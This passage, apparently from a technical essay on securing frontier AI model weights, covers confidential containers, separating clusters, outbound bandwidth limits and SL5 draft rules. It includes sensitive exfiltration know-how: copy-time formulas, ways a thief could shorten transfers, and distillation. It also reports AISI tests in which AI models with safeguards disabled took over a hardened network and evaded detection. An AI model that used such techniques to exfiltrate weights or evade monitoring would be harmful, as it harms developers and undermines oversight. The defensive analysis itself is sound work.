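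Confidential Containers still had serious problems. It failed to verify what the host mounted into the virtual machine, so a malicious host could mount an encrypted image, wait for the virtual machine's software to decrypt it, then read the contents and change the container's files. One CVE concerned the driver for the virtual network card, which accepted a length from the host without checking it and could be made to access memory out of bounds. Even the strictest policy wouldn't stop an attack through a driver, because such an attack makes no request to the agent.

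A compromised controller can do damage even when every pod passes its own check. In a database cluster, the controller numbers the pods, and pod 0 becomes the leader. A compromised controller could start two pods numbered 0, creating two leaders that write conflicting data. Confidential Containers protects each pod but not the relations between pods. A large model spread over several machines also needs each pod to have the right role, though a mix-up in roles would more likely cause an outage or wrong answers than a theft.

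The host can also interfere with timekeeping. Liu and colleagues found that timing errors introduced by the host could affect Gramine, Mystikos and Occlum, and they criticise an interface for setting the clock in Confidential Containers. This could matter for a design like C8s, which has no separate way to revoke certificates and relies on them expiring. If a host could turn back a pod's clock, the pod might accept an expired certificate.

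Some of these orchestration dangers were already known. Johnson and colleagues listed tampering with layers, commands and mounts in 2023, and several of the flaws that Liu and colleagues cite come from earlier advisories. Liu and colleagues tested version 0.11.0 of Confidential Containers and reported their findings to the developers, so later versions may behave differently. Their study is still the best evidence that these systems need testing before a developer stops protecting the control plane.

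### What the protection costs

Johnson and colleagues measured how much Parma slows workloads on a server with a 32-core AMD processor. Encrypted memory slowed a standard set of computing tests by 13% on average, with individual tests ranging from 1% to 38%. It slowed an NVIDIA inference server by 26%. The execution policy added a further slowdown of about 1% or less, so a developer that already uses encrypted memory has little reason to skip the policy. Johnson and colleagues don't mention a GPU in the test server, so the 26% may not apply to large models, which run mostly on GPUs.

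For C8s there are only the vendor's estimates:

| Cost | Node-level boundary | Pod-level boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start a pod | Seconds | An extra boot; tens of seconds if the cloud has to create a machine |
| Extra memory per pod | Low | A few hundred megabytes |
| GPU sharing between pods | Possible | Impossible while the pod runs; each pod needs a whole GPU or a fixed partition |

This overhead would affect a cluster running thousands of small services far more than one serving a large model. A server with a terabyte of weights needs whole GPUs anyway, and a few hundred megabytes is less than 0.1% of the memory its weights occupy. Loading the weights already takes up most of its startup time. Asad and colleagues recommend node-level boundaries for inference by a single company, partly to share GPUs. For the largest models, that advantage is small, and the stronger separation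 of a pod-level boundary may matter more.

Updates could be the greater burden. Liu and colleagues note that when the rules for releasing keys depend on an exact policy, every new image, even one with an urgent security fix, requires changes to both the policy and the rules. Looser rules would speed up fixes but give the control plane more freedom over what the nodes run. An exact policy seems preferable for nodes that hold weights, provided the developer has practised an emergency release, because a team that finds the process too slow during an outage will be tempted to loosen the policy.

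### Physical attacks and side channels

All these designs leave some attacks out of scope. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers proprietary models in confidential virtual machines, excludes a malicious guest image from the model's provider, flaws in the inference code, a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, side channels, physical attacks and denial of service. C8s and Parma also exclude side channels.

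The exclusion of physical attacks is the most awkward for a developer that expects attacks from states. Asad and colleagues trust whoever houses the machine not to probe its memory connections or swap its memory modules. They cite three attacks, BadRAM (2024), Battering RAM (2025) and TEE.fail (2025), as evidence that current designs are vulnerable to someone with physical access. In a public cloud, the company that houses the machine usually also runs the hypervisor. C8s therefore relies on the provider's data-centre staff while guarding against its software and administrators, which is reasonable only if the staff and administrators are separate groups. By contrast, Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's two highest security levels call for protection against physical attacks.

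### Accelerators that check their own code

The designs above rely on the main processor to protect the GPU. C8s pairs each GPU with a processor that supports confidential computing and anchors attestation in that processor. The weights pass unencrypted through the processor's protected memory before the processor re-encrypts them for the GPU. A flaw in the confidential virtual machine could therefore expose the weights even if the GPU is secure.

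Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. Programs on the main processor then pass along encrypted data they can't read, and need no protected environment of their own. The SL5 draft requires a version of this. Rule SC-49 requires hardware that separates the accelerator from its host, so that only the accelerator controls access to its memory. Even a privileged administrator on the host can't override that control. Rule SI-7(15) requires the accelerator to verify signatures on the code it runs, which moves the final check from the node to the chip.

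In the example, if weights are readable only inside the accelerator, and the accelerator runs only approved code, the node add-on and the node runtime leave the boundary for theft. Source approvals, the build service and the signing key remain, with a total risk of 3.0%. But the supplier of the accelerator's firmware is a new dependency, and a 1% risk there would bring the total back up to 3.9%.

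Even with signature checks, a compromised host could combine approved operations in a way that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. Firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. The second remedy doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

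The weights of a large model also often span many accelerators. The confidential inference paper leaves the security of the links between accelerators out of scope, while the SL5 draft requires the hardware to encrypt this traffic. The draft also tells developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

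Current products don't meet these rules. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's protected environment for memory isolation and code verification, and vendors don't claim that commercial designs resist physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so the researchers urge AI developers to negotiate with chip makers while the chips are still being designed. They want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

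## Separate clusters and limits on outbound data

Accelerators that check their own code may not be available for years, and the software that checks workloads on today's nodes has had serious bugs. A developer therefore has to plan for an attacker who takes over a control plane despite these checks. Keeping the weight nodes in a separate cluster makes it less likely that the compromised control plane runs them. If the attacker reaches the weights anyway, a limit on outbound data slows the theft.

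### What still joins two separated systems

Operators can set weight nodes apart in several ways, and each leaves something that both sides share.

| Boundary around the weight nodes | What both sides still share | What an attacker on the other side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace | The control plane, and often the nodes themselves | A permission that covers the whole cluster, or a container escape on a shared node |
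| Node pool | The control plane, and add-ons that run on every node | Control of the API server, or a powerful add-on's token |
| Cluster | The sign-on service, cloud account, registries and release tools, unless the developer duplicates them | Control of any one of these |
| Air-gapped network | The path for new releases, the suppliers, and people who work on both sides | A malicious release that passes review, or an insider |

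A node pool is a group of nodes that operators manage together, such as all the machines with one type of GPU. If a pool is reserved for the model server, a container escape in another pool doesn't directly expose the weights. However, one API server still controls every pool. A separate cluster is the first option in the table with its own control plane.

Teams tend to build a separate cluster for model weights with the tools they already have. One Argo CD installation can deploy to many clusters, one Terraform account may be able to rebuild them all, and both clusters may accept logins from the same sign-on service. An attacker who compromises any of these shared systems can reach the nodes that hold the weights, so the second control plane adds little protection. A properly separate cluster has its own registries, deployment controller, administrator accounts and credentials.

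New software still has to get in. A narrow path for approved releases could work as follows:

1. The ordinary pipeline builds and signs an image, and two people approve it.
2. A transfer service copies the image, its signature and its configuration to a staging area at the boundary.
3. A program inside the boundary checks them against its own list of signers and versions, and discards anything else.
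4. The inner registry stores the image, and the inner deployment controller rolls it out.

Nobody outside the inner cluster needs a credential for its API server. The path into the cluster should also carry data only inwards, because replies on an ordinary network connection travel outwards, and a thief can hide data in them. A data diode prevents this by having a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside, but the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived. Engineers who want to know whether a rollout worked need a separate outbound channel, which needs its own limit on how much data it can carry.

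Separation doesn't shorten the list of eight components from the earlier example, because weight nodes in their own cluster still need an API server, a registry and the rest. It lowers the chance that each one falls, since fewer people and programs can reach it. Suppose it cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2% for the two registries, the deployment controller, the API server and the node add-on. The total risk is then

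1 − 0.99³ × 0.998⁵ ≈ 3.9%,

about half the original 7.7%. A developer can also overdo it. Ten separate clusters that all serve the same model have ten API servers, and a thief needs only one of them. At 0.2% each, the chance that at least one falls is about 2%, twice the risk assumed for the single shared API server.

The strongest form of separation is hard to apply to a public service. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls "airgap" an underspecified term for systems that have to be connected. OpenAI prefers isolation that lets AI systems work offline, at least for the most sensitive workloads. It wants similar isolation for the management networks, since managing infrastructure requires access to it. Owners of cryptocurrency can keep their keys in "cold wallets" that never go online, but model weights are useful mainly while people can send requests to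 the model. A public service therefore always has at least one outbound channel, the one that carries its replies.

### How long a copy takes

The weights are very large and the replies are small, so a developer can try to make the channel too narrow for a theft. The time a thief needs is

*T* = (*N* × *b*) ÷ (*k* × *S*),

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* the bits per weight in the stolen copy, *k* the number of exits, and *S* the capacity in bits per second that legitimate traffic leaves free at each exit. A trillion weights at one byte each are 8 × 10¹² bits. The table assumes one exit with all its capacity free.

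| Limit | Time to copy everything | Share copied in one hour | Share copied in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 45% | All |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4.5% | All |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 0.45% | 54% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 0.045% | 5.4% |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 0.0045% | 0.5% |

OpenAI aims to detect a serious concern and pause the activity within roughly an hour. The European Commission received its first alerts five days after the theft of its AWS key. A 10 Mbit/s limit on outbound data leaves a comfortable margin if a developer reacts within the hour, but it is inadequate if the reaction takes a week.

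Some defenders never react to an intrusion. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes exercises in which CISA's testers gained domain-level control at two organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. An alert is also useless unless someone can cut the connection, and OpenAI says it wants to explore remote "kill switches" that isolate a data centre.

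A thief can copy the weights in pieces, even stopping for a month between them, because a released model's weights normally stay the same while it is in service. The total amount of data that can leave over the model's service life therefore matters more than the length of a single transfer. A year at 1 Mbit/s is enough for almost four copies. At 100 kbit/s, the model would probably be obsolete before the thief had finished one.

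Other changes shorten the times:

| Change to the 1 Mbit/s case | Time to copy everything |
|---|---|
| None | 93 days |
| The thief compresses each weight to 4 bits | 46 days |
| Ten exits with 1 Mbit/s each | 9.3 days |
| A busy service leaves 3.2 Mbit/s free | 29 days |
| All three, with 3.2 Mbit/s free at each exit | 35 hours |

Developers often store each weight in 4 bits to run a model on smaller machines, usually with a modest loss of quality. A thief can do the same to shorten the transfer. Going down to 2 bits would halve the transfer time again but damage the model more. If the developer already serves the model in 4 bits, the thief gains less from compression.

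A cluster may send replies, logs, measurements and backups over different links. A limit on each link is much weaker than the same limit on their combined traffic. Clusters in different places create the same problem, because a thief who controls ten of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each.

The limit on outbound data has to leave room for legitimate output at the busiest moments. A token, the unit of text a model produces, averages about four bytes in English, so a service that generates 100,000 tokens per second sends 3.2 Mbit/s. If the developer sets the limit at twice that, a thief can use the other half without disturbing any customer. With the same margin, a thief could send out a full copy of the weights from a service ten times as busy in under three days. Images and video need far more capacity than text. Splitting a busy service across several clusters helps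 if the thief controls only one, because the thief can then use only that cluster's spare capacity.

### Who can lift the limit

According to OpenAI's 2024 account of its research clusters, outbound controls block all traffic by default and permit a short list of destinations. OpenAI used Kubernetes network policies to define how workloads communicate with outside services. Such a policy is a record in the API server, so an attacker who controls that server can delete the policy or add a destination. The list also doesn't limit how much data leaves. If the list includes a storage service where anyone can rent space, a thief may be able to send the weights to their own account there.

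| Where the developer sets the limit | Who can lift it | Does it survive a compromised control plane? |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes network policy | Anyone who can edit the cluster's policies | No |
| Firewall on the node | Anyone with administrator rights on the node | No, if the control plane can start privileged pods |
| Cloud firewall or gateway | Whoever controls the cloud account or its infrastructure tool | Yes, if nothing in the cluster has rights over that account |
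| Separate rate-limiting device | The device's administrators and its supplier | Yes |
| A link that can't carry more | Someone on site who installs a faster one | Yes |

An outbound limit is valuable because of this independence. Perfect protection for one of the eight components barely reduces the yearly risk of theft, but an outbound limit applies whichever component is compromised. If a thief who has reached the weights gets a full copy out only one time in ten, the yearly risk drops from 7.7% to about 0.8%. This works only if the thief can't switch the limit off. If the orchestrator sets the limit, the limit won't stop an attacker who controls the orchestrator, which is the case it is supposed to cover.

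Rule SC-7(10) of the SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce the limit on outbound data, so that it holds even if nobody notices an attempt to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring, accounting of the bandwidth used and checks for hidden data, but treat these as further layers that may fail. They leave the rate open, to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker. The rule also assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

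### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold model weights. It considered these limits more experimental than its other new controls. Anthropic expected to lower the rates until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's systems. To develop the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also improved its ability to detect intrusions.

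Anthropic gave no rate in that report and didn't specify what enforces the limit, so outsiders can't place it in the tables above. The company also removes some details from its public safety roadmap, partly, it says, to avoid informing attackers about its protections.

The 2025 report described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which might eventually be necessary. In a later account, Anthropic reports that it built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and ran workloads in them to test how much that security would reduce productivity. It looked for the systems that would take longest to change and has begun putting the necessary controls into production. It did not focus on matching physical security. It planned to move inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future".

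The SL5 draft puts two boundaries around the weights. The outer one encloses the SL5 Network, which has no connection to external networks. Within that network, rule SC-7(21) isolates the Weight Enclaves, where training, inference and research on a model's internal workings take place.

This design doesn't suit a public chatbot, because nothing in the SL5 Network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research and would gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 among the open questions.

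The draft suggests staying within the limit by placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and shortening the output that leaves it. A developer can remove the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which cuts the output by about 90% if the model writes ten words of reasoning for each word of the answer. A strong model inside the enclave can also send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside then carry out.

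These restrictions hinder training across several sites the most. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, the draft bans direct network links between enclaves, and anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. In ordinary distributed training, the machines exchange updates at every step, often several times a minute. One full update for a trillion weights at two bytes each is 2 TB, which would take half a year to send at 1 Mbit/s. A courier who carries it across once a day averages 185 Mbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchange by disk as a speculative option for some kinds of training, and concede that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule.

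Releases slow down too, mostly for reasons other than the limit. A software fix is small and travels inwards, so its delay comes from testing and signing. If the developer trains a new model in one enclave and serves it from another, however, someone has to carry the weights between them on disk. Investigating faults also takes longer. Sending out an 80 GB copy of a crashed server's memory would take more than a week at 1 Mbit/s, so someone with clearance to enter the enclave has to diagnose the fault there.

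### What the limit doesn't protect

An outbound limit protects only large files. At 1 Mbit/s, an attacker can send out a 10 MB adapter in 80 seconds. Sending 5 GB of source code, about as much as the attackers took from Mistral, takes 11 hours. Passwords and encryption keys take almost no time. Thiergart points out that a developer's most valuable research secrets can be a couple of lines of code, which makes them much harder to protect than weights.

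Someone who controls the model server can also use the model where it is, since requests and answers are as small as any customer's. Without copying any weights, they could collect its answers and train an imitation on them, a process called distillation. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original. A limit of 1 Mbit/s lets through about 2.7 billion tokens a day.

Tampering needs no outbound data. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the research, because a rival who can't overtake a developer may still be able to slow it down. In a separate project, Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. This could expose a swapped model. It might also make it harder to hide stolen weights in replies, because altered replies would no longer match what the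 model should have produced.

### How much compromise to assume

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), weakens the objection that planning for a compromised control plane is excessive if it already has good defences. It covers tests of three OpenAI models in a simulated company network whose designers had planted no route for an attacker.

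*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network that SpecterOps helped build and whose security architecture the NCSC helped review. The network had separate Windows sign-on systems for corporate work, management and research, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a machine with network access but no account. It had to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator, which would give it control of that domain's Windows systems.

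Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the headline suggests, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. However,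 Zorz notes that larger budgets, better tools or a human partner could have improved the results.

The network was small and ran on Windows, with no Kubernetes cluster and no cloud services, so the success rate doesn't carry over to a developer's weight nodes. The test is still relevant to separation because the models crossed into a research domain with its own administrators, and one mistake in a router removed a layer of defence from a carefully designed network. The models did not have to copy anything large. A password hash of this kind is 16 bytes long, so no outbound limit would have delayed it.

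Other evidence about defended systems is more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Its success rate in evading detection was 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, which suggests that active defenders would have made a difference in AISI's test. Before Astra's release, however, OpenAI could not rule out that the model met its "Critical" threshold, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

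Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in the use of AI in real attacks since September 2026, but that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

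The low price may matter more than the success rate. At $168 each, 100 attempts cost about $17,000. If each independently had a 1% chance of succeeding against a well-defended cluster, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and every failure may alert the defenders. But a developer can no longer assume that each attempt will take weeks of an expert's time and that attackers will therefore give up.

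It therefore seems right to design the outbound limit on the assumption that an attacker will at some point control the orchestrator. The design still has to trust some device, and a rate limiter that does one job, has its own administrators and accepts no logins from the company's sign-on service is a much smaller target than a control plane.

### Whether isolation slows research too much

Even supporters of isolation admit that it has drawbacks. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, warned in 2025 that strict government-style separation of information would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Few engineers would want to move to a remote data centre. A developer that isolates its research early may also lose ground to competitors that don't.

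The objection is strong for research. People who study a model's internal workings need large amounts of data about them, and training across sites may become impossible. Running experiments on weaker models outside the enclave helps many researchers, but not those who need to study the strongest model.

The objection that isolation slows research is much weaker for serving a finished model. Serving only requires text to go in and out, the software changes less often than research code, and few engineers need to touch the weights. The main costs are a second set of tools, staff to maintain them, and GPUs that can't easily switch to research when customer demand is low. These add to the company's expenses more than they delay researchers. A developer can start with a dedicated serving cluster that has its own outbound limit, which doesn't require an air gap, while it works out how much isolation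 is practical for its research.

Developers can reduce the burden further by waiting to adopt the strictest rules until the threat justifies them. The SL5 task force wants them to be able to switch to its highest level within six months of deciding to. But buildings and chips take years to prepare, so a developer that waits for the threat before ordering them won't be able to switch that quickly.
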